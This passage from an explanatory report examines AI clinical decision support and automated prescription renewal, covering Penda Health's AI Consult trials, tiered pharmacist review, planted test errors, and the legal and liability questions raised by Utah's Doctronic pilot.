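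The physicians knew that AI makes mistakes and didn't have to use it, so a short training course is unlikely to be enough protection for the top tier. However, the trial compared physicians who received flawed advice with physicians who received good advice. Part of the gap may come from the good advice helping, so we can't tell from the result how much worse the flawed advice made physicians than they would have been without AI.

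Ong and colleagues' pharmacists, who missed more dosing errors with a language model's help, may have had the same problem.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest tests with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship, see most of its patients without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit and shows one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow is a warning that the clinician may open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can then disregard.

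Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how an AI tool helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow box from the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened with her stethoscope and heard a whoosh, which can be a sign of a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed that he had one. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the others are seldom wrong.

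With AI Consult, the clinician makes the plan and the software reviews it, which reverses their roles in the tiered design. It still shows how busy clinicians respond when software disagrees with them.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who did or did not have the tool. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. These are the results for the main study period:

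| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters agreed only modestly on whether a treatment plan contained an error (an agreement score of 0.22, where 1 is perfect). They counted problems such as a missing follow-up plan as errors, so many of the errors were not dangerous.

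Clinicians largely ignored the red warnings at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. It also ran the software silently for clinicians without the tool to measure the same rate. In the first weeks, the rate was between 35 and 40 per cent in both groups, so seeing the warnings made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the warnings and found that most were sound.

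Penda then made the software faster, chose a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4.3 per cent in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, to 12.7 per cent. Because Penda fixed the software and started coaching at about the same time, the study can't separate their effects. Coaching also didn't help everyone, since the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved got worse towards the end.

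The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered checking the plan when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. The final version checked each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moved on to the next. A tiered system can avoid this awkwardness by withholding draft answers from patients until the reviewer approves them.

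Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested whether patients did better with AI Consult in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, though it was too small to rule out rare harms.

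Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that detecting one would take a trial of about 139,000 people. Serious harm from routine renewals is probably rarer still, so a trial of automated renewals would have the same problem.

The most revealing part of the trial concerns 1,000 red warnings that an expert panel reviewed one by one:

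| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the AI's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly: 918. Neutral: 40. Somewhat or clearly not: 42 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully: 195. Partly: 573. Not at all: 232 |
| Was the clinician's decision to follow it or not justified? | Yes: 284. No: 716 |

Clinicians went entirely against the advice in only 232 decisions, so they had followed it at least in part in at least 484 of the 716 decisions that the panel faulted. They seem to have made some of the recommended changes and skipped others that mattered. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage clinicians to use the tool.

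At least when the software challenged a plan they had already written, these clinicians trusted it too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. A reviewer who starts from the software's plan may trust it too much. If so, who writes the first plan affects judgement as much as the reviewer's general attitude to AI does.

Another limitation is that Penda's main measure, the left-in-red rate, improves whenever a clinician follows the software, even for the roughly 4 per cent of red warnings that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate. Coaching clinicians to comply is sensible when the software is usually right and they usually ignore it. An operator who does this in a sign-off queue should also measure how often reviewers reject bad advice, because the coaching may train them to accept errors they are paid to catch.

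### Why tiering cuts both ways

The case for tiers is that a pharmacist with fewer cases can give each one more attention. With 200 cases in an eight-hour day, the pharmacist in the earlier example has 2.4 minutes for each. If the software releases 150 of them by itself, the pharmacist has almost ten minutes for each of the remaining 50. If five of the day's six errors are among those 50, one case in ten contains a mistake, compared with one in 33 across all 200.

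With tiering, one of the six daily errors reaches a patient without review, so the pharmacist has to make up for it by catching more of the other five. Tiering therefore offers the most where the existing review is poor. A hurried pharmacist who used to catch 30 per cent of the six errors missed 4.2 a day, so tiering helps if that pharmacist catches more than 36 per cent of the remaining five. A careful pharmacist who used to catch 70 per cent missed only 1.8 a day, and would have to catch more than 84 per cent for tiering to help.

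Rare errors are easier to miss. Experiments on visual search have repeatedly found that people overlook a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, and airport baggage screening has the same problem. Suppose better software cuts the error rate in the original queue of 200 cases a day from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The pharmacist then meets about three errors in a five-day week. If boredom lowers the catch rate from 70 to 30 per cent, the pharmacist misses only 0.42 errors a day, so patients are safer than before. But the review now prevents only about one error for every 1,100 cases.

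The danger is that a faulty software update could push the error rate back up to 3 per cent. If the pharmacist responsible for catching errors has got used to approving clean cases for months, 4.2 errors a day get through until someone notices.

How monotonous a pharmacist's queue is depends on why cases are sent there. A case like Tom's, sent because of a specific interaction, is likely to contain a real problem. A stable patient's atorvastatin renewal is sent only because of its default tier and will nearly always be fine. Mixing the two could keep the pharmacist more alert than reviewing only routine renewals. A designer could also move the safest renewals to retrospective review once good data support it.

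The tier label can also be unreliable. At Penda, physicians found a meaningful error in the treatment plan in 68.1 per cent of visits where the tool's last colour for treatment was red, 54.0 per cent where it was yellow, and still 33.6 per cent where it was green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30 per cent whatever the colour.

Penda added the green tick because clinicians were pausing in case a warning was still coming. That made the tool quicker to use, but a tick can easily look like approval. In a pharmacist's queue, "no interactions found in the dispensing record" would be a safer label than "low risk", because the pharmacist could see what the software had checked.

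### Planted test errors

The most direct way to measure attention is to put cases with known mistakes into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. The Michigan and Pakistan experiments used the same principle outside the clinic, and both found differences in performance that an agreement rate might have hidden.

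One case a day with a planted error would take up 0.5 per cent of a daily workload of 200 cases. After 20 working days, a pharmacist who catches 14 of the 20 errors has an estimated catch rate of 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who catches 30 per cent, but not to rank colleagues. Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, which may help keep reviewers alert.

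The test cases need to resemble mistakes the software makes. If every planted error is a tenfold overdose, pharmacists will learn to look for overdoses and may still approve a woman's previous dose of apixaban when she has just turned 80. Each case should belong to an invented patient, so that a missed error can't send medicine to anyone. Reviewers who miss errors should get more time or better information before they face discipline, or they will protect themselves by rejecting good advice.

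### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who records a decision before seeing the software's can't simply copy it. Trials of this approach have had mixed results. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In one, by Yin and colleagues, physicians diagnosed more accurately when the AI's advice came after their own first answer. In the other, by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's reading from the start. Those who saw it after making their own reading rarely changed their minds and found it less useful.

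Both results make sense because committing to an answer protects people from bad advice but also makes them reluctant to accept good advice, as Penda's clinicians seem to have been. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether the person or the software is more often right.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 50 American pharmacists with the pill-checking task. In one version, the AI's verdict was visible throughout. In the other, the verdict appeared only if it differed from the pharmacist's decision, and the software prompted the pharmacist to confirm or change that decision. Pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after every vial. When the AI wrongly challenged a correct fill, trust fell by about two points more than it did after the same kind of mistake in the version with the visible verdict. The difference is small, but the effect of false challenges adds up, and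 a pharmacist who has lost trust in the software may dismiss a correct challenge.

Lester and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who saw the AI's explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more. People who also received a recommendation made better decisions too, but did not learn as much.

Where reviewers don't have time to decide every case before seeing the software's answer, a designer could hide the answer in a random 5 or 10 per cent of cases, without telling reviewers in advance which ones. Comparing their decisions with and without the answer would show how much it influenced them, and would add little work.

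### Workload caps and review times

Capping the number of reviews protects the time clinicians need to exercise judgement, though the evidence for a cap is mostly observational. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported losing more vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The busier shifts may also have been harder in other ways. The Houston study that linked pharmacists' mistakes to their workload has the same limitation.

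Neither study gives a daily case limit that an operator could adopt. A sensible limit depends on the mix of cases, because reviewing 200 cetirizine questions in a day is very different from reviewing 200 apixaban renewals. An operator could set its own limit by plotting each reviewer's catch rate on planted errors against the number of cases already reviewed that day and finding where the rate begins to fall.

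A rule that caps reviews at 100 cases also has to specify what happens to the 101st. That case should go to a second reviewer, as should any case that a pharmacist doesn't answer in time. If the software releases it instead, the cap lets cases skip review on the busiest days.

Review time is easy to track, since the software already records when a case opens and closes. It works well as a minimum, because nobody can read Ruth's handover in four seconds, which is all that Mayo's pharmacists spent on a quarter of their orders. Above that minimum, slower reviews aren't necessarily better. When the AI's advice to reject the wrong pills was correct, pharmacists who saw its confidence took 5.4 seconds on average and got 96.1 per cent right, while those who saw only its verdict took 6.3 seconds and got 91.8 per cent right.

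Variation in a reviewer's time from case to case is a more useful sign of judgement than long reviews. If an operator rewards long reviews, people will leave cases open while they do something else. The pharmacists in the eye-tracking study looked longer when the advice was wrong, so a reviewer who spends eight seconds on both a routine renewal and a planted error probably isn't reading either one. Review times are best used to decide whose work to examine more closely.

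### Whether anyone has tested the full design

Each study so far has tested only part of the three-tier design. TACTiC tested whether people could select a statin for themselves, Mayo simulated the automatic release of hospital orders, and AI Consult graded warnings in clinics where a clinician saw every patient.

Separate results for each part of the design can't simply be added together, because the parts affect each other. A looser threshold in the lowest tier changes how many cases the pharmacist sees and how many of them contain errors, which in turn changes how well the pharmacist catches those errors. A trial of the whole design would have to run all the parts together to capture these effects.

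Such a trial could start by measuring how many errors reviewers catch. A medium-sized pharmacy service could randomly assign pharmacists to a tiered queue or to one containing every case, then count both the planted errors they miss and the real errors the software releases. Distinguishing a catch rate of 70 per cent from one of 50 per cent takes about 100 planted errors in each group, and somewhat more if a few reviewers handle most of them. The service could do this in a few months. Testing whether patients come to less harm would take far more people, probably on the scale of Mateen's 139,000.

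## Legal authority and liability

Before opening any tier, an operator has to answer four legal questions: whether the software is a medical device, who may authorise the medicine, who may dispense it, and who is liable for harm. A clinician's sign-off changes most of the answers, even if the clinician barely looked at the case. The table summarises US law.

| Use of the software | Is it a medical device? | Who authorises the medicine? | Who supplies it? | Who is likely to answer for harm? |
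|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-prescription advice, released without review | Probably, though FDA leaves much low-risk software alone | The buyer | Any shop | The operator and developer |
| Advice that a pharmacist reviews | Not if the pharmacist can check the basis for it | The buyer, or a prescriber if the medicine needs a prescription | A shop or pharmacy | The pharmacist and the operator |
| Advice that a physician reviews | Not if the physician can check the basis for it | The physician | A pharmacy | The physician and the operator |
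| Prescription renewals, released without review | Probably | Disputed | A pharmacy | Disputed |

### Advice for clinicians and advice for patients

FDA can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress made an exception for some clinical decision support. Software qualifies if it meets four conditions:

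1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It makes its recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A pharmacist's screen for Tom's ibuprofen request can meet all four criteria. A chatbot that advises Maya about hay fever fails the third because Maya isn't a professional. A pharmacist may well recognise a wrong dose, but most patients have no way to check.

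FDA relaxed its guidance on the exception in January 2026. It no longer plans to enforce the device rules just because software gives a clinician a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate. The distinction between clinicians and patients is in the statute, so new guidance can't remove it. But FDA can choose not to enforce the rules, and it has long made that choice for some low-risk patient software, such as symptom checklists that tell people when to see a doctor. Suggesting cetirizine for familiar hay fever is fairly similar to what those checklists do, much more so than telling someone on a blood thinner which painkiller to take.

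The fourth condition concerns independent judgement, but whether software meets it depends mainly on the maker's intent and what the screen shows. Software that shows the reasons for its advice and lists its sources could probably meet the condition even if the pharmacist spends four seconds on each order. Meeting it is therefore not evidence that anyone reviews the advice properly.

### FDA and the Utah pilot

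Doctronic and the state of Utah treat renewing a prescription as practising medicine, which states regulate. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the software also meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Both views could be right. IT Brief UK reports that Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the system could fall under state control because it acts as a practitioner, but noted that FDA has said it can regulate AI used in diagnosis or treatment.

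FDA has not publicly approved Doctronic's pilot or moved to stop it. In February, *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Zinsmaster, 2026) reported that the agency had declined to comment because it considered the pilot outside its remit. In July, a spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that FDA had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for permission. A company that copies Doctronic therefore takes the risk that FDA will later change its position.

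A second federal law, which is harder to avoid, lets pharmacies dispense a prescription medicine only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and a state can't waive it. Utah's solution is to put a doctor's name on the order. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician signs and approves every renewal, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Approval by protocol resembles a standing order, which lets a nurse give a vaccine without asking a doctor each time, but a nurse has a licence and can notice that something is wrong with the patient. No court has yet decided whether software can fill the nurse's role.

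H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, would let an AI count as a licensed practitioner if state law authorises it to prescribe the medicine and FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the software. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025. Bressman noted in April 2026 that it had not left committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Even if the bill passed, Doctronic would need FDA authorisation to qualify.

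Bressman sees the bill as a sign that the law is at least unsettled, because the bill would be unnecessary if AI could already prescribe. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Doctronic can answer that a physician is the legal prescriber and that its software needs no licence.

### What Utah waived

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the state set aside its own rules for a particular company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions of a year each. The agency that normally enforces the rules has to agree. For Doctronic, that is the Division of Professional Licensing, and the agreement changes four things:

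| Ordinary rule | What the state agreed |
|---|---|
| Only a licensed professional may authorise a prescription | Doctronic's software may authorise renewals for Utah residents, and the Division won't treat this as unlicensed practice |
| A telehealth provider may not prescribe from a questionnaire or the patient's own history alone, unless the two already have a relationship | The software complies if it follows the interview steps in Doctronic's proposal |
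| A telehealth provider must keep medical records and make them available to the patient | The software is exempt |
| The Division can discipline clinicians for unlawful or unprofessional conduct | The Division won't discipline a clinician solely for being the named prescriber of these renewals |

The last concession applies only if the clinician has no direct contact with a patient or another health care provider. A physician who phones Ruth about her bruises or answers a pharmacist's question may therefore not be protected, which creates a strange incentive for physicians to lend their names without speaking to anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now tells the public that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which suspends enforcement of some of those standards against named prescribers.

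The concession covers only clinicians Doctronic employs or contracts with. A pharmacist at an ordinary pharmacy who dispenses a Doctronic renewal can still face discipline for missing an obvious error.

All other laws still apply, including federal and privacy law, and patients can still sue. Either side can end the agreement at any time. The agreement's first term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November, which suggests the state extended it.

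Utah's medical licensing board has limited power over these decisions. When it asked for a suspension in April, the Utah Department of Commerce replied that the board's role was advisory and that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the Office, but the Office and the Division still decide.

The waivers now extend beyond renewals. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported in October that Utah had authorised an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne, limited to topical treatments such as creams. Doctors review every case, and at first two Utah physicians must independently approve each prescription. Acne is a low-risk place to start, but the legal argument is weaker than for renewals because no clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the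 medicine. If the software analyses photographs of the skin, it also fails the first condition of the federal exception, even though physicians check its work.

### Who answers for a mistaken renewal

Suppose that software renews apixaban at the old dose for a 58 kg woman who needs half as much now that she is 80, and she has a serious bleed. If her own physician had made the mistake, she could identify the clinician, the licensing board and the insurer. Jaiswal and colleagues, as Nonalgorithmic reports, point out that automated renewal spreads the responsibility over five parties. Applied to this case, the chain looks like this:

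| Party | Possible fault | What might limit a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software didn't apply the label's dosing rule | Its terms require arbitration and cap damages |
| Physician | Approved faulty renewals earlier, or lent a name to this one | The physician may never have seen her case |
| Pharmacy | Dispensed the old dose although it knew her age | It may not have known her weight |
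| State | Allowed the pilot to continue despite warnings | The law says the state isn't responsible for claims arising from a company's participation |
| Patient | Gave the wrong weight | An honest mistake may reduce her compensation |

Each party can plausibly blame another. The physician may say that the software chose the dose, the developer may say that a physician authorised it, and the pharmacy may say that it received a valid prescription. American courts haven't settled whether software like this counts as a product. If it does, the patient may be able to recover damages because the software was defective. Otherwise, the patient will generally have to prove negligence, and there is no established standard of care for chatbots.

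Besides the general rule in the Utah Code, Doctronic's agreement requires the company to cover claims against the two agencies that signed it. This protects taxpayers from a risk the company chose to take, but it also affects the agencies' incentives, because they decide when to relax physicians' review and bear little of the financial cost if they do so too early.

A patient who sues would need to show what the software asked and what she answered. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision, but its exemption from the duty to make medical records available could make that log hard for her to get. Sending every patient a copy of their answers and the software's decision would cost almost nothing, and might also help some patients spot a mistake before taking the medicine.

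### Doctronic's terms of service

In March 2026, Stanford Law School noted that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for its system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected in its May memorandum. It reasoned that software involved in issuing prescriptions was exercising clinical judgement, which is what exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The current version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* meets most of its objections:

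| Clause | What Utah proposed | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Remove it completely | No longer among the general limits on liability |
| The service creates no doctor–patient relationship | Delete it for renewals | Applies to the free chatbot but not to renewals |
| Damages can't exceed $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | Stop applying it to renewals | Replaced, for renewals, by the limits of the applicable insurance |

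The terms now refer to a physician–patient relationship that the renewal service establishes, so Jaiswal and colleagues' criticism that the terms denied one is out of date, at least for renewals. A patient who sues for malpractice normally has to show that the physician owed her a duty of care. Under the new wording, a named physician would find it harder to argue that she was never a patient.

The new cap only partly meets Utah's request. The terms don't specify how much the insurance covers, and one software error can injure many people at once. Suppose a policy pays at most $3 million a year, and a faulty update injures 20 patients who each lose $500,000. The insurance would cover only 30 per cent of their $10 million in claims. A physician who misjudges one patient's dose is much less likely to exhaust a policy.

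Another clause excludes "special" and "consequential" damages, and the exception for renewals removes only the $200 cap, not this exclusion. In injury cases, lawyers often use "special damages" to mean medical bills and lost wages, which would be a large part of a claim for a major bleed. A court or arbitrator might refuse to apply the exclusion, but Doctronic could remove the doubt by exempting renewals.

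Patients still agree to individual arbitration, except for small claims and a few other disputes. They can opt out by writing to Doctronic within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms, but few are likely to do so before anything has gone wrong. The terms also ban class actions, which matters most when a fault causes many small losses, since hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over a wasted prescription. Arbitration is usually private, so other patients may never hear about a fault. The state should hear more, because Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of, and list legal actions in a final report.

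Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, according to Nonalgorithmic, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk" if patients come to harm. Utah says that every company in the programme must either have cover for AI-related harm or insure itself. Doctronic's original agreement contains no such clause, so other states that copy it should add one, with a minimum amount of cover. They should be especially careful about self-insurance, because the same error that injures patients could also bankrupt the start-up that promised to pay them.

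### Rules in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's device rules have no general exception for software that advises clinicians. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally at least a class IIa device, which an independent body must assess before sale. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that recommends apixaban doses could therefore face the strictest class even if a physician approves every dose.

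The EU's AI Act adds duties for such devices, including human oversight and record-keeping. These duties were due to apply from August 2027, but EU institutions have moved to postpone them to August 2028. Neither law lets software prescribe, and each member state decides which professionals may prescribe.

Europe differs most on liability. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on defective products expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link. Manufacturers can't use a contract to limit their liability to the injured person, so a cap like Doctronic's wouldn't protect them against these claims.

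In Britain, the main obstacle for the lowest tier is the pharmacy medicine class. Software may ask the questions before someone buys emergency contraception, but *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* require a pharmacist to make or supervise the sale. Recent reforms concern delegation to registered pharmacy technicians, not to software. An unsupervised chatbot should suggest only general sale medicines and refer people to a pharmacy for other medicines.

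China sets the most direct limit. Its 2022 national rules on online medical care forbid AI from replacing a doctor in a consultation and from generating prescriptions automatically. Sanya's platform complies because it only checks doctors' prescriptions, but Utah's autonomous renewals would not. A ban like this makes it easy to identify who is responsible, but it can't ensure that doctors think about the software-generated drafts they sign.

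### Four ways to authorise the software

Device approval is the most established route. It would set one national standard, require evidence before patients use the software, and let FDA order a recall if something went wrong. Bressman objects that FDA designed its system for hardware and for programs with narrow uses, such as reading scans, whereas one generative model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and counsel patients. FDA had not authorised any generative model when Bressman wrote in April. The objection is strong for a general medical chatbot but much weaker for software that renews 20 psychiatric medicines at an unchanged dose. FDA could test such a product against a fixed set of safe and dangerous cases and repeat the test after every major update.

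Bressman would instead license AI somewhat as states license clinicians, with tests of competence before it starts and continued monitoring afterwards. The proposal is modeled on American medicine after the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed how unevenly medical schools trained their students and led to common standards. Bressman thinks passing a medical exam is no longer a meaningful test for AI. The assessment would have to look for AI's particular weaknesses, such as inventing facts, agreeing too readily with the patient or giving different answers to the same question.

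A licence suits software that does many jobs, but revoking it is a weaker penalty for a company than for a doctor. The doctor loses a career, while the company can retire one model and apply again with another. Suspending a popular system could also leave thousands of patients without prescription renewals on the same day. The licence would have to cover a specific version, because an update can change how the software behaves overnight.

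Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. ABC News reports that many follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank whose founder also co-founded the software company Palantir. The institute's health policy director attributes the opposition mainly to economic fears among doctors and other health workers. Those fears may be real, but pointing to them doesn't answer the objection about missing blood tests. Bressman wants common national standards and warns against a patchwork, which separate state licences could produce.

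The third option is to keep a physician legally in charge. It needs the least new law, satisfies the federal rule on prescriptions and gives an injured patient a named person to hold responsible. The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the country, also prefers AI that supports physicians to AI that replaces them. However, a physician can satisfy the law just by signing. One who approves hundreds of renewals a day may take the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching, while the developer makes most of the decisions. Supervision is a sound basis for the top tier if the physician has the time and information to disagree, but the term does not accurately describe renewals that no physician sees.

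A regulator that authorised the software as an experiment would be admitting that nobody yet knows whether it is safe. Researchers would publish a protocol in advance, an ethics board would approve it, and patients would give informed consent. Some patients would receive ordinary renewals for comparison. An independent committee could stop the trial, as the ethics board stopped the University of Pennsylvania's alert trial.

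Utah's waiver has some of these features, including consent, a time limit and regular reports. The Utah Code also requires the state to audit participants. But the agreement has no comparison group, and Bressman criticises the wider practice of letting companies define their own benchmarks and study performance after launch. The Office says it must approve any benchmark and that outside clinicians help it decide, which partly answers the criticism about benchmarks but doesn't address the one about studying performance after launch.

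Other states could easily copy the waiver without improving it. Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among the states with similar programmes. It also describes the SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. The bill would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, which is a long time for an experiment, especially one without a comparison group.

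For autonomous renewals, a trial is the best first step of the four options, because regulators can't sensibly set a standard for device approval or a licence until someone has measured the renewal error rates of both the software and ordinary care. But a trial would be slow and expensive, and even a large one could miss a rare harm. It also wouldn't create permanent authority, so a legislature would still have to change the law if the results were good.

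## Relaxing review in stages, and the results from Utah

Under Utah's plan for Doctronic's software, physicians would approve every renewal at first, and the state would let them step back in stages if the results were good. Utah didn't begin with a trial comparing the software with ordinary care. Staged review limits harm while a system is new. Whether it can also show that the system is safe depends largely on how many cases each stage covers and what counts as a good result.

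### The three phases

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians do | Measures added in this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the software approves; physicians' agreement rate; share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy |
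| Two | The next 1,000 | Review every decision afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | Review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction; time from request to pharmacy |

Sources disagree about the first number. Medical Economics (2026) reported at launch that physicians would review the first 250 renewal decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic gave a similar account in November. But Schedule B of the signed agreement, which contains Doctronic's proposal, requires review of only the first 250 patients in total "processed through the system", whatever medicines they take. The other accounts could describe a stricter practice, since Doctronic may review more cases than it has to and the Office's director can amend the proposal in writing.

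The formulary sorts its medicines into at least nine classes, so a separate count for each would require advance review of at least 2,250 decisions. Separate counts would also prevent a run of blood-pressure renewals from ending prior review for blood thinners. Even so, the classes are too broad. "Inflammation/Pain" includes cetirizine, asthma inhalers, prednisone and ketorolac, and 250 uneventful antihistamine renewals are very weak evidence that software can safely renew prednisone.

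The agreement has no pass mark for any of its measures, and some of them can improve as the software gets worse. A less careful system approves more requests, and patients may be happy with a service that gives them whatever they ask for. The agreement also sets no deadline for the phase-two reviews, which the Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board would happen "soon after the prescription is issued". For a blood thinner, that should mean before the patient takes the first tablet.

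### What a clean record can prove

Suppose 250 renewals cause no harm. As in the statin trial, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of cases. That limit is the rate *p* at which *n* renewals would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

| Renewals without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm | Harms per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
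|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These limits are optimistic because they assume that someone would notice every harm. Doctronic has to report only the harms it becomes aware of, and a patient who bleeds three weeks after a renewal may never mention the chatbot to the hospital. If Doctronic hears about only one harm in five, 250 renewals with no reported harms are compatible with a true harm rate of up to 6 per cent.

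The first phase can't test unsupervised release, because a physician can stop any dangerous renewal. A lack of harm in that phase is evidence that the software and the physician are safe together. How often the physician had to intervene is a more useful figure. Only the 1,000 patients in phase two receive renewals that nobody checked beforehand, and even if none of them are harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

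The evidence is much weaker for individual medicines. Spread evenly over 192 formulary entries, 250 patients provide only about one case each. One safe renewal of flecainide is compatible with a harm rate of up to 95 per cent. After all 1,250 patients, each medicine would have six or seven cases, and even if all were safe, the upper limit would fall only to between 35 and 40 per cent.

Real requests cluster around common medicines, so rare ones get even less testing. A medicine that accounts for one request in 1,000 has a 78 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 250 requests and a 29 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 1,250. In phase three, the software could therefore be allowed to renew a medicine without prior review even if it had never handled that medicine before.

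Evidence about how software handles one medicine can partly apply to another if the same mistakes are possible with both. Lisinopril and benazepril are closely related blood-pressure medicines, so software that asks the right questions about one will probably handle the other correctly. It would make sense to group medicines by what could go wrong, such as a missed potassium result, and count cases separately for each group.

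### Legion's pass marks

Legion Health's psychiatric pilot sets pass marks, which Doctronic's agreement does not. Clinicians and the software must agree in over 98 per cent of cases in the first phase and over 99 per cent in the second. If those phases cover 250 and 1,000 cases, matching the number of patients in Doctronic's phases, the pilot can have at most four disagreements in the first and nine in the second.

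Setting the pass mark in advance makes it harder for the company or the state to explain away a poor result. But the sample is so small that chance still affects the outcome. Software with a true agreement rate of 97 per cent would pass the first phase about 13 per cent of the time, and software with a true rate of 99 per cent would fail it about 11 per cent of the time.

More seriously, the mark treats all disagreements alike. Either four unneeded escalations or four renewals for patients with undetected mania would give 98.4 per cent agreement, which is a pass. A better rule would count dangerous releases separately and delay the next phase if there were even one. It would also require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors, because careless reviewing raises the agreement rate.

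### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for Doctronic's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. It escalated the other 28 per cent, and physicians considered 31 per cent of those escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 cases, that works out roughly as follows:

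| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software escalated the case | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The 65 cases matter most for safety because the software would have renewed the prescription, but the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Critics had pointed to this gap when they objected that the software lacked patients' full health records. Some of the requests may have been unnecessary, since physicians differ in how often they order tests. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that none of the disagreements rated by then was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", and that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

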